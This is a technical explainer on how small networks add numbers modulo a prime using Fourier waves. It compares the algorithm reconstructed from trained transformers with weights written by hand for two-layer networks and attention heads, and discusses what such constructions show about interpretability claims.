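# Rebuilding the Fourier algorithm for modular addition by hand and comparing it with trained transformers

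## The task, the trained transformer and the algorithm attributed to it

Modular addition of a and b modulo p gives the remainder when a + b is divided by p. A twelve-hour clock works this way, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37. The task has become a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers from its weights and internal values. Small transformers (the type of network behind large language models) learn modular addition almost perfectly, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reconstructed an algorithm from the weights of one of them. The algorithm turns numbers into angles on a circle. It is explicit enough that a person can write it into a network's weights without any training and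 compare the result with the trained network.

### The task and the network

Modular addition is a classification problem for a neural network, which has to pick one of p possible answers, 0 to p−1. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared the task to a Sudoku, since the network is given part of the addition table and must fill in the blanks. Each number is input as a separate symbol, without digits or an order, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6.

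Nanda and colleagues used the prime p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. They trained on 30% of these, about 3,830, and tested on the rest. The input has the form "a b =", and the network gives its answer at the "=" position. Their main network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix turns this list into a vector of 128 numbers. A one-hot vector picks out one column of the matrix, so the embedding is a lookup table that can hold any function of a. The network then adds a learned vector for the position in the input. Attention carries information from a and b to the "=" position. Each head forms a weighted average of transformed embeddings, with weights that depend on a and b. In the trained network, the weight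 on "=" itself averages only 0.1% to 0.4% per head, so each head in effect splits its weight between a and b. The result goes to the neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU).

Two more matrices turn the 512 neuron outputs into 113 logits, one score for each candidate answer c. A side path carries the output of attention past the neurons to the logits, but accuracy stayed the same when Nanda and colleagues set that path to zero. They therefore multiplied the two matrices together and treated the logits as the neuron outputs multiplied by a single neuron-to-logit map, W_L. They later used W_L to identify the frequencies the network relies on.

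The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. Uniform guessing over 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, about 4.73, whereas the trained network's loss on unseen pairs ended near 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on all the training pairs, with the AdamW optimiser and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each step, so only weights that help lower the loss stay large.

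### Grokking

Networks trained on this task often show grokking, meaning that they fit their training examples early and become accurate on unseen ones only much later. Power and colleagues, who first reported the effect, found their most dramatic case in division modulo 97, training on half of all pairs. Training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps, while accuracy on the other half took close to a million steps to reach that level. The gap is smaller but equally clear in Nanda and colleagues' addition network, where test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

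The cause of the delay is partly disputed. Weight decay speeds up grokking, and some set-ups seem to need it, but it is not a general condition. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking on this task without weight decay or some other regularisation. They divided their main run into memorisation (up to epoch 1,400), the gradual formation of a general solution (up to 9,400) and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what remains of the memorised solution (up to 14,000). To place these boundaries they used restricted and excluded loss, two measures that keep or delete chosen frequencies in the logits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also finds three stages, in which memorisation comes first and weight decay later prunes the leftovers. However, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking in a simpler two-layer network with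 plain gradient descent, a squared-error loss and no regularisation, and the division example of Power and colleagues also ran without weight decay.

For the question of mechanism, the network's state at the end of training matters most. By then it is right on nearly 9,000 pairs outside its training set. It cannot be retrieving stored answers for these pairs, so its weights must implement some rule, but we can't tell which rule from accuracy alone.

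### The discrete Fourier transform

An early hint of the Fourier algorithm came when Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition. They joined each number to the one 8 places further on and saw that the numbers lay along a loop. Functions on a loop are naturally described in terms of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform is the standard tool for writing them that way.

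The discrete Fourier transform expresses any function f on the points 0 to p−1 as a constant plus sines and cosines with frequencies w_k = 2πk/p, where wave k goes through k full cycles over the p points. For odd p, k only needs to run from 1 to (p−1)/2, because on whole numbers the cosine at p−k equals the cosine at k, and the sine differs only in sign. With p = 113 there are 56 frequencies with two waves each. Adding the constant gives 113 functions for 113 values, and the sum reproduces f exactly. The constant is the mean of f. The coefficient of cos(w_k x) is 2/p times the sum of f(x)cos(w_k x) over all x, and the sine coefficients use the same formula with sin in place of cos.

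Take p = 5 and let f be 1 at x = 0 and 0 at the other four points. The mean is 0.2. Both cosine coefficients are 2/5 × 1 = 0.4 and both sine coefficients are 0, so

f(x) = 0.2 + 0.4 cos(2πx/5) + 0.4 cos(4πx/5).

At x = 0 the terms add up to 1. At x = 1 they add up to 0.2 + 0.124 − 0.324 = 0, and they also add up to 0 at the other three points. A single spike therefore contains every frequency in equal amounts. By contrast, the list 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309 is the wave cos(2πx/5), so its transform has exactly one nonzero coefficient.

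The trained transformer's embedding matrix resembles the second list. When Nanda and colleagues took the Fourier transform of the matrix across its 113 inputs, only 6 of the 56 frequencies had sizeable coefficients. A matrix with no special relation to these frequencies would have its magnitude spread across all 56.

Quantities further inside the network depend on both a and b, so they are described with a two-dimensional Fourier basis. This basis consists of each of the 113 basic functions of a multiplied by each of the 113 basic functions of b. Weighted sums of these 12,769 products can represent any function on the 12,769 pairs (a, b). A wave in a + b needs only two of the products, since the cosine of the sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines.

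### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues claim that their trained networks proceed as follows, for a small set of frequencies k.

1. The embedding encodes each input number x as the pair cos(w_k x) and sin(w_k x).
2. Attention and neurons together form cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) by the addition formulas, in which α stands for the angle w_k a and β for the angle w_k b:
 cos(α+β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
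 sin(α+β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β
3. With γ for the angle w_k c, the map W_L computes cos(w_k(a+b−c)) for every candidate c as
 cos(α+β)cos γ + sin(α+β)sin γ
 and adds the results over the frequencies to give the logit of c.

In geometric terms, step 1 places each number at an angle on a circle, step 2 adds the two angles, and step 3 turns the result back by the angle of c to check whether it lands at zero. Step 1 is easy because a lookup table can store any values, including sines. Step 3 is also easy because, for a given c, cos(w_k c) and sin(w_k c) are fixed numbers that can be stored in the weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. No linear map can do this, so the network has to compute the products with attention and ReLU. If two networks that both work with sines and cosines use different methods, they most likely differ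 in step 2.

The score peaks at the right answer because a cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of full turns. The angle here is 2πk(a+b−c)/p, which is a whole number of turns exactly when p divides k(a+b−c). Since p is prime and k is smaller than p, that happens only when p divides a+b−c, which means that c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, with p = 113, a = 100, b = 50 and c = 37, the difference a+b−c is 113, so the angle is k full turns and the cosine is 1 without a separate step that subtracts 113.

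One frequency is enough to rank the correct answer first, but the margin is very small. With k = 14, a candidate that is off by 8 scores cos(2π × 112/113) = 0.998, against 1 for the correct one. No other single frequency does better, because for every k some wrong candidate has an angle 1/113 of a turn from zero. Adding several frequencies widens the margin because their highest-scoring wrong candidates differ. At an offset of 8, the cosine for k = 35 is −0.990, so the two frequencies sum to about 0.01, compared with 2 at the right answer. Their sum is still 1.96 at an offset of 16, but a third frequency, k = 52, lowers it because its cosine is negative there. With all 56 frequencies in equal amounts, the sum would be 56 at the right answer and −½ at every other, just as the two cosines sum to −½ at wrong answers in the five-point example.

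Trained transformers use far fewer frequencies. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the key frequencies, which carry nearly all the weight in W_L, are k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The embedding contains a sixth frequency, but it plays no significant part later in the network. Four more runs that differed only in their random starting point had three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies themselves also differed, and one run had 40, 44 and 53. The number also depends on the set-up. In a two-layer network with 512 neurons that He and colleagues trained on the complete table for p = 23, each neuron was tuned to a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11 possible frequencies.

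Nanda and colleagues attribute the algorithm to the transformer based on four kinds of evidence: periodic structure throughout the weights and activations, addition formulas they could read off the neurons through W_L, sine and cosine polynomials that fit most individual neurons well, and experiments in which they removed frequencies or replaced components. None of these involves a complete network with hand-written weights.

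### What "re-implementing" can mean

Building the algorithm by hand is a way to check the claim that a trained transformer uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many of the field's laboratories, write that interpretability work has commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions, and that some explanations that looked convincing later turned out to be false. They recommend construction as one check, because someone who really understands part of a network should be able to build a substitute for it. They cite Cammarata and colleagues (2020), who replaced the parts of a curve detector in an image-recognition network with simple handcrafted ones. There is no general method for doing this yet. Sharkey and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can develop ways to hand-code weights that faithfully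 represent a hypothesis and can replace a subnetwork they claim to understand.

Modular addition is an obvious task for trying to rebuild a network's algorithm by hand, because the network is tiny, the hypothesis is a formula, and anyone can check every possible input. But people use "re-implementing the algorithm" to mean three procedures that test different things.

A researcher can replace the network's logits with a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)) and measure the loss again. If the fit is close, the network's output has the form that the algorithm predicts. A close fit is only weak evidence of how the network computed that output, because any internal computation that produces the same logits would fit equally well.

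A researcher can also replace a single part of the trained network, such as its neurons' activations, and leave the rest unchanged. This is closest to what Sharkey and colleagues ask for. The unchanged weights provide a check that the researcher does not control. They were trained together with the original part, so the network will generally give wrong answers if the substitute gets something important wrong. This checks only the features of the part that affect later computation, and a formula for a neuron's output is still not a set of weights that produces it.

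One can also write all the weights from scratch. Gromov did this for a two-layer network, giving a closed formula for every weight, and argued that gradient descent arrives at approximately the same solution. Such a fully specified network proves that the architecture can carry out the algorithm. But this approach has the weakest built-in link to the trained network, because it uses no trained weights. The link has to be established by comparing the two networks afterwards, and its strength depends on what one compares.

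*Assign and Add* (2026), a study of a model that combines variable assignment with modular addition, makes such a comparison. It plots the input to neuron 70 alongside Gromov's formula for frequency 11. The two match almost perfectly, which the paper takes to suggest that the model implements the circuit already known from the literature. This may well be right, but the plot covers only one neuron and shows its input before the nonlinear step that has to do the multiplication.

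### The question

Suppose someone writes a network by hand with the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. The trained network answers very nearly all of them correctly. Does this match show that the trained network uses the Fourier algorithm?

A match between the hand-built and trained networks supports the explanation to the extent that a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce it. Matching accuracy is therefore weak evidence, because every correct method of addition has the same accuracy, including a table of 12,769 stored answers. The key frequencies match because the builder copied them from the trained network. This match looks more specific than accuracy but is also weak evidence, since the formula would have accepted other frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53.

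The trained network has a few key frequencies that nobody programmed into it. How much this reveals about its algorithm depends on what else could produce them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trace the sparse frequencies in two-layer networks to the data. In their account, the statistics of the modular addition table are cyclic shifts, the discrete Fourier transform separates them, and the frequencies then develop almost independently during training. If so, we should expect waves from the symmetry of the task, and finding them would be only weak evidence for any particular way of combining them. However, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a lone neuron on the task does not always leave it with a single frequency, although a network of one neuron is very different from one with 512.

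In the two-dimensional transform, cos(w_k(a+b)) and cos(w_k(a−b)) consist of the same two products, cos(w_k a)cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a)sin(w_k b), with opposite signs in the first wave and equal signs in the second. The second wave is useless for finding a sum, but a measurement that records only which frequencies are present, and how strongly, cannot distinguish the two waves. At least one rival mechanism, known as Pizza, has logits that depend on a−b as well as on a+b.

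## Writing the weights of a two-layer network by hand

To carry out the Fourier algorithm, a network has to multiply a wave in a by a wave in b and end up with the wave in a+b but not the one in a−b. Gromov wrote down weights that do this in a network much simpler than the transformer, with a single layer of neurons between input and output and no attention. The input is a one-hot vector for a and another for b, so each neuron has a separate lookup table of p weights for each number. The neurons square their total input instead of applying ReLU, which makes it possible to work out the logits exactly.

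### What a single neuron computes

Each neuron has one frequency k and two phases, φ1 and φ2. With w short for w_k = 2πk/p, its weights are as follows.

- The weight for the first number is cos(wa + φ1).
- The weight for the second number is cos(wb + φ2).
- The output weight to candidate c is cos(wc + φ1 + φ2).

The neuron adds its two inputs and squares the total. Let A stand for wa + φ1 and B for wb + φ2. Since cos²A = ½ + ½cos 2A and 2 cos A cos B = cos(A+B) + cos(A−B), the square expands to

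(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A+B) + cos(A−B).

Squaring therefore supplies the product of the two waves. However, it produces the waves in a+b and a−b in equal amounts, along with three terms that involve only one of the numbers or neither. The output weight has to separate the useful wave from the rest. Multiplying any cosine by cos C, with C = wc + φ1 + φ2, gives half the cosine of the difference of the two angles plus half the cosine of their sum. The five parts of the square then become nine terms:

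| Part of the square | Contribution to the logit of c |
|---|---|
| 1 | cos(wc + φ1 + φ2) |
| ½cos 2A | ¼cos(w(2a−c) + φ1 − φ2) + ¼cos(w(2a+c) + 3φ1 + φ2) |
| ½cos 2B | ¼cos(w(2b−c) − φ1 + φ2) + ¼cos(w(2b+c) + φ1 + 3φ2) |
| cos(A+B) | ½cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(a+b+c) + 2φ1 + 2φ2) |
| cos(A−B) | ½cos(w(a−b−c) − 2φ2) + ½cos(w(a−b+c) + 2φ1) |

The term ½cos(w(a+b−c)) contains no phases, because A+B contains φ1 + φ2 and the output weight subtracts the same amount. This term is the score the Fourier algorithm requires. Each of the other eight terms contains φ1, φ2 or both.

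A single neuron can't add a and b. Its contribution to the logits is its squared input times a fixed wave in c, so that contribution is largest at the same candidate whatever a and b are. The network can compute the sum only by combining the logit contributions of many neurons with different phases.

### Cancelling the unwanted terms

Gromov draws φ1 and φ2 at random for each neuron and uses every frequency many times. With N neurons, the useful terms add up to N/2 at the right answer, since each equals ½ there. The unwanted terms have random phases, so they partly cancel and typically add up to only about √N. With 100 neurons, the useful terms total 50 and the unwanted terms about 10. With 2,000 neurons, the totals are 1,000 and about 45.

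The cancellation is approximate, and for p = 113 the right answer has to score higher than 112 wrong ones on each of 12,769 input pairs. A rare large deviation can make a wrong answer score highest, so accuracy reaches 100% only when the network is wide enough. Gromov found that trained networks reached 100% at a smaller width than his networks with random phases, and he thought this was because the optimiser can tune individual phases.

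Evenly spaced phases cancel the unwanted terms exactly. The following example is a new calculation, not taken from Gromov's paper. Take nine neurons with the same frequency, and let φ1 and φ2 each take the values 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3 in every combination. If an unwanted term contains φ1 once or twice, the three values of φ1 give three cosines with phases a third of a turn apart, which sum to zero. The other unwanted terms contain φ1 three times or not at all, so changing φ1 does not affect them, but they all contain φ2 once or twice and cancel when φ2 takes its three values. Nine copies of ½cos(w(a+b−c)) remain, so the logit of c is 4.5 cos(w(a+b−c)).

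For p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, the nine neurons have these squared inputs:

| | φ2 = 0 | φ2 = 2π/3 | φ2 = 4π/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 = 0 | 1.26 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| φ1 = 2π/3 | 0.00 | 3.17 | 1.06 |
| φ1 = 4π/3 | 2.67 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

The output weights depend only on φ1 + φ2, so the neurons fall into three groups of three. The groups with φ1 + φ2 equal to 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3 (mod 2π) have total activations of 2.33, 0.80 and 5.87. Their output weights to c = 2 are −0.22, −0.73 and 0.96, so they contribute −0.52, −0.59 and 5.61, giving a logit of 4.50. The logits for c = 0 to 6 are −1.00, 2.81, 4.50, 2.81, −1.00, −4.05 and −4.05. The highest is at c = 2, which is 9 mod 7.

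Two phases per number are too few. With φ1 and φ2 each equal to 0 or π, four neurons cover all the combinations, but doubling either phase gives a whole number of turns, so the terms with 2φ1, 2φ2 or both do not cancel. The logits are 8 cos(wa)cos(wb)cos(wc), which is the same for c and p−c. The network outputs 0 for 5 + 4. Its weights are all clean waves at the same frequency as before, and each neuron satisfies Gromov's rule for the output phase. It fails only because of how the phases are spread across the neurons, which a list of its frequencies would not show.

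Gromov's formula also covers some other tasks, because the first layer is a lookup table and can store cos(wa² + φ1) instead of cos(wa + φ1). With squares in both input tables, the network computes a² + b² modulo p with 100% accuracy. For (a+b)², the output weights need a square root modulo p, and numbers that have a square root usually have two. Gromov's weights use only one and give the correct answer about 51% of the time, whereas the logits of a trained network respond to both.

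### Neurons that use ReLU

The trained transformer's neurons apply ReLU, so it matters whether the construction depends on squaring. Gromov found by experiment, but did not prove, that the same weights also work with ReLU, although they need a larger width to reach 100% accuracy.

Pairing neurons shows why ReLU can replace squaring. Suppose two neurons have the same frequency, but the second has both φ1 and φ2 shifted by π. If the first has total input x, the second has −x. Their output weights are identical because φ1 + φ2 changes by a full turn. With ReLU, the pair contributes max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x| times the shared output weight. With squaring, it contributes 2x² times that weight. Both functions have the same value at x and −x, and both contain the product of the two waves. If the activation is x or x³ instead, the two neurons cancel.

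He and colleagues found this pattern in a network they had trained with ReLU for p = 23. When they replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x², x⁴ and the exponential function, but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x and x³.

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang and colleagues supply a proof for ReLU. They use Gromov's weights with independent random phases and calculate what a neuron contributes on average. The total input cos A + cos B equals 2 cos s cos t, where s is half of A+B and t is half of A−B. Averaging the ReLU output over t leaves a multiple of |cos s|. This function repeats twice for every full turn of s, so it contains a wave in 2s, which is the wanted wave in A+B. After multiplication by the output weight, the average contribution to the logit of c is

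4/(3π²) × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The factor is about 0.135, compared with 0.5 for squaring. Every neuron's average contribution therefore has the right form, and the mean over many neurons settles towards it. For a given pair (a, b), a network with D neurons gives the right answer with a probability of at least

1 − 2p exp(−DΔ²/72), where Δ = 4/(3π²) × (1 − cos(2π/p)).

This tends to 1 as D grows, which is enough to prove the proposition, but it is nearly useless for estimating the width needed. For p = 113, Δ is about 0.0002, and the formula gives a probability above zero only for networks with at least about 9 billion neurons. Much of this excess arises because the proposition allows every neuron to have the same frequency. If the transformer's five key frequencies appear equally often, the same argument requires about 92,000 neurons. Even this is a conservative bound on a sufficient width, and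 real networks can work with far fewer.

The nine-neuron network is an extreme case. It still gets all 49 sums modulo 7 right if its neurons apply ReLU instead of squaring. For 5 + 4, the logit is 0.97 at c = 2, 0.70 at c = 1 and 0.51 at c = 3. The two neighbours no longer have equal logits because the cancellation is inexact. Squaring produces only a few waves, but ReLU produces an infinite series of progressively weaker ones, and no finite set of phases cancels all the unwanted ones. The remaining waves shift the peak of the logits by up to 8.5 degrees. This doesn't change the answer when p = 7, because neighbouring candidates are 51 degrees apart. When p = 113, they are only 3.2 degrees apart, so a shift of that size would move the peak by more than two candidates. A ReLU network for p = 113 therefore needs more phases, more frequencies or both.

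### One phase for both numbers

Gromov's neurons have separate weights for the two numbers, a and b. He and colleagues studied a network that adds the two input vectors first, so each neuron uses the same lookup table for both. This forces φ1 and φ2 to be equal. The output phase is then 2φ, where φ is their common value.

In the table of nine terms, this change affects the two that contain φ1 − φ2. Their phases vanish, so ¼cos(w(2a−c)) and ¼cos(w(2b−c)) remain for any choice of φ. The other six unwanted terms contain 2φ or 4φ, and spreading the phases can still cancel them. He et al. give two conditions for this and also require all neurons to be equally strong. Phase symmetry means that, within each frequency, the sines and cosines of 2φ sum to zero over the neurons, and so do those of 4φ. Frequency diversification means that every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 is present and has the same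 number of neurons.

For squaring neurons that meet these conditions, He and colleagues proved an exact formula for the logits. With N neurons per frequency, each of unit strength, the logit of c is N/2 times the total of

- −1 for every candidate,
- p/2 if c is the right answer,
- p/4 if c is the remainder of 2a, and
- p/4 if c is the remainder of 2b.

They call this a flawed indicator function because it has false peaks at twice each input, whereas a true indicator function is 1 at the right answer and 0 everywhere else. The right answer still has the highest logit, by a margin of Np/8, and scaling up the weights brings its probability arbitrarily close to 1.

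Three phases per frequency, again 0, 2π/3 and 4π/3, satisfy the symmetry condition. For p = 7 there are three frequencies, so a complete network with three phases for each also has nine neurons. On 5 + 4 its logits are 3.75 at c = 2, 1.13 at c = 1 and c = 3 (the remainders of 8 and 10), and −1.5 elsewhere. The margin is 2.63, compared with 1.69 for the nine neurons that shared one frequency. With so few neurons, covering more frequencies increased the margin more than removing the false peaks did.

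He and colleagues also measured the loss of such networks when the phases are badly spread. With all frequencies present and phases drawn from the full circle, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. With phases confined to the interval from 0 to 0.4π, it was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 that uniform guessing would give for p = 23. Widening the interval did not always lower the loss, which was 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for phases up to 1.2π but 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for phases up to 1.6π. This is probably because the conditions involve only 2φ and 4φ, so phases spread over an interval of length π already cancel perfectly, and 1.2π is closer to π than 1.6π is to either π or 2π.

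The false peaks look different one frequency at a time. The useful wave and the two that refuse to cancel combine into

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The logits now depend on a−b as well as on a+b, as they do in Pizza. With p = 113, the first factor ranges from 1, when a = b, down to about 0.0002. It never reaches zero for odd p, so each frequency on its own still ranks the right answer first. But for some pairs a frequency contributes almost nothing, and the logits depend almost entirely on the other frequencies. This factor disappears when a and b have separate, well-spread phases. Two networks can therefore have the same frequencies and perfect accuracy while only one has logits that depend on a−b.

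### How many frequencies a network needs

One frequency is enough for perfect accuracy, but the correct answer's margin over the best wrong candidate can be small. With p = 113 and k = 14 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and a candidate that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five key frequencies of the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, the correct answer scores 5 and the same candidate scores about 1.40. The best wrong candidates are then those off by 16, which score 2.59, so the margin is 2.41, about 1,600 times the margin with k = 14 alone.

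This difference affects the loss but not the accuracy, which depends only on which logit is highest. With one frequency, the cosine would have to be multiplied by about 10,000 to match the trained transformer's loss of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. With the five key frequencies in equal amounts, a factor of about 7 is enough. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it should favour networks that use several frequencies.

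Forty-five squaring neurons, nine for each of the five key frequencies, make a complete network for p = 113. With the evenly spaced phases of the small example, its logits are exactly 4.5 times the sum of the five cosines, and it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly. Multiplying its output weights by 1.5 gives a loss of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷. The scaled network matches the trained transformer in accuracy and key frequencies, and very nearly in loss, but it has no attention, no ReLU, and fewer than a tenth as many neurons. It forms the products of sines and cosines by squaring, which the transformer has to do in some other way. A match on these three measures therefore does not show how the trained network multiplies.

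He et al. set the weights of networks by formula and measured how the loss changed with the number of frequencies. Averaged over the possible choices of frequencies, the loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all of them.

For larger p, the number of frequencies needs to grow only slowly. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, considered logits that are sums of m cosines in a+b−c with randomly chosen frequencies. Their theorem concerns the chance that the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. This chance is at least ρ if

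m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.156 and ρ = ½, the condition reduces to m > ln p. For p = 113, ln p is 4.73, so five random frequencies have at least an even chance of a margin above 0.78. Raising that chance to 95% requires eight frequencies. If p were about a million, an even chance would require 14. The transformer's five frequencies have a margin of 2.41, considerably above 0.78.

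McCracken and colleagues call the result a theorem but acknowledge that its proof is partly heuristic. They replace each cosine with a parabola that is accurate only near the peak, and they treat a random choice among whole-number frequencies as a random point in a continuous space. The parabola slightly overestimates the margins. A crude approximation near the end of the proof has a larger effect here, in the opposite direction. Without it, the same argument gives five frequencies about a 91% chance of a margin above 0.78 for p = 113, instead of 50%. The slow growth with ln p is therefore more trustworthy than the exact constants.

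The theorem says how many frequencies are enough for a good margin, not how many a trained network will have. McCracken and colleagues trained transformers and simpler networks for a wide range of moduli, and the number of frequencies they found did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Networks with a single frequency were rare and appeared only at the edge of the training settings that worked. However, networks with a single hidden layer and one-hot inputs, the type for which Gromov wrote his weights, learned all the available frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why.

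## Writing the weights of a transformer by hand

A transformer can multiply a wave in *a* by a wave in *b* using either its neurons or its attention heads. Networks without attention use their neurons. An attention head can do it because it multiplies vectors by weights, and both depend on the inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this use of attention crucial to the Fourier algorithm. Anyone who writes a transformer by hand must choose which part multiplies the waves, and either choice can give a network that adds correctly.

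### How attention multiplies

At the "=" position, a head puts nearly all its weight on a and b. Suppose the weights are 0.5 + δ on a and 0.5 − δ on b, and let v_a and v_b be the transformed embeddings (called values) that the head averages. Its output is

(0.5 + δ)v_a + (0.5 − δ)v_b = ½(v_a + v_b) + δ(v_a − v_b).

If δ were constant, this would be a linear mixture of something about a and something about b, with no products. But δ depends on both numbers. The head gives each position a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. As Nanda and colleagues point out, the "=" symbol is the same in every input, so the score of a number is simply an entry in a lookup table s. With only two positions to share the weight, softmax reduces to

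0.5 + δ = 1 / (1 + exp(s_b − s_a)),

which for small score differences gives δ ≈ (s_a − s_b)/4. The last term of the head's output is then about ¼(s_a − s_b)(v_a − v_b). Multiplying out the brackets gives s_a v_b and s_b v_a, each of which is a function of one number times a function of the other.

Some trained networks appear to multiply in this way. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise, to add modulo 23, using pictures of letters to represent the numbers. The attention weights and the values both concentrated on frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Just before the neurons' activation function, products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominated, and waves in a single number had largely disappeared. Attention most likely formed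 these products, because the neurons had not yet applied their activation function.

### Three heads that add two numbers

The following network was derived for this report and adds modulo p with one frequency k, three heads and no neurons.

Complex numbers keep the formulas short. Let w = 2πk/p and z_a = cos(wa) + i sin(wa). In the network, z_a is a pair of coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Multiplying two such numbers adds their angles, so z_a z_b equals cos(w(a+b)) + i sin(w(a+b)), which gives the pair that the Fourier algorithm needs. Squaring doubles the angle, so z_a² is a wave of frequency 2k.

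The embedding stores z_x and z_x² for every number x, which takes four coordinates. The "=" symbol has zeros in those coordinates and uses a fifth that is zero for every number. Each head uses this fifth coordinate to compute its scores and to keep its attention weight on "=" negligible. The position vectors are all zero. The heads work as follows, where ε is a small number such as 0.05.

- The cosine head has scores 4ε cos(wx) and values z_x. Its output is approximately ½(z_a + z_b) + ε(cos wa − cos wb)(z_a − z_b).
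- The sine head has scores 4ε sin(wx) and values i z_x, which are the same points turned by a quarter of a circle. Its output is approximately ½i(z_a + z_b) + iε(sin wa − sin wb)(z_a − z_b).
- The uniform head has equal scores, so it always splits its weight evenly. Its values are −(1+i)z_x − 2εz_x², and its output is −½(1+i)(z_a + z_b) − ε(z_a² + z_b²).

The transformer adds the outputs of its heads. The two difference brackets, cos wa − cos wb and i(sin wa − sin wb), combine into z_a − z_b, so the cosine and sine heads together contribute

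ε(z_a − z_b)² = ε(z_a² + z_b² − 2z_a z_b).

The uniform head cancels the squares and the averages, each of which depends on only one number, leaving a total of −2εz_a z_b. The output weights for candidate c, −cos(wc)/(2ε) and −sin(wc)/(2ε), turn this total into the logit cos(w(a+b−c)).

For p = 7, k = 1, a = 5 and b = 4, with ε = 0.05 and the exact softmax, the numbers are:

| Head | Weight on a | Weight on b | Output, cosine coordinate | Output, sine coordinate |
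|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.534 | 0.466 | −0.5388 | −0.7227 |
| Sine | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.6898 | −0.5801 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.1288 | 1.2054 |
| Sum | | | 0.0222 | −0.0974 |

The formula −2εz_a z_b gives 0.0223 and −0.0975, so the approximation error is less than 0.0001 in either coordinate. The logits for c = 0 to 6 are −0.22, 0.62, 1.00, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90 and −0.90. The highest is at c = 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

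The only approximation is the use of a straight line in place of softmax. At ε = 0.05 the line is off by at most 1.3%. This error matters more for p = 113, where the peak of the logits must not move by more than 1.59 degrees, half the gap between neighbouring candidates. The error moves the peak by at most 1.53 degrees, so the network answers all 12,769 pairs correctly with a single frequency. A smaller ε would reduce the error but require larger output weights. The score differences in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues are much larger, from roughly −5 to 5, but a straight line still explains 97.5% of the variation in the attention weights.

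The network needs the stored squares when a = b. The two values are then identical, so a head's output is the same however it divides its attention weight, and attention can't multiply anything. The answer comes entirely from z_x², which the embedding already stores. More generally, (z_a − z_b)² equals −4 sin²(w(a−b)/2) × z_a z_b. Without the squares, the network would still be about 99% accurate, because it would be right on the 12,656 pairs with a ≠ b and do no better than chance on the other 113. However, its logits would depend on a−b.

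The trained transformer can't be using this construction, even though two of its heads do form products. In the hand-built network, the answer reaches the logits by the path around the neurons. Setting that path to zero would reduce the hand-built network's accuracy to chance, but it left the trained network's accuracy unchanged. To handle the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, this construction would also need their doubles, which are equivalent to 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, but the trained embedding has only one sizeable frequency besides the key ones. Five frequencies would also take eleven heads, two for each frequency and a shared uniform head, and the trained network has four. It must therefore do at least part of the multiplication in its neurons.

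### What the builder is free to choose

Many different sets of weights can carry out the Fourier algorithm, so anyone building a working network by hand has to make at least the following choices.

- Frequencies. For p = 113 there are 3,819,816 ways to choose five frequencies out of 56, and the formula gives the right answer with every one of them.
- Phases. The builder can turn the circle for any frequency by an angle θ, which multiplies z_a z_b by a rotation of 2θ, and correct for this in the output weights. If neurons do the multiplying, the builder must choose their phases too.
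- Logit scale. Multiplying all logits by the same positive number changes the loss but leaves every answer the same.
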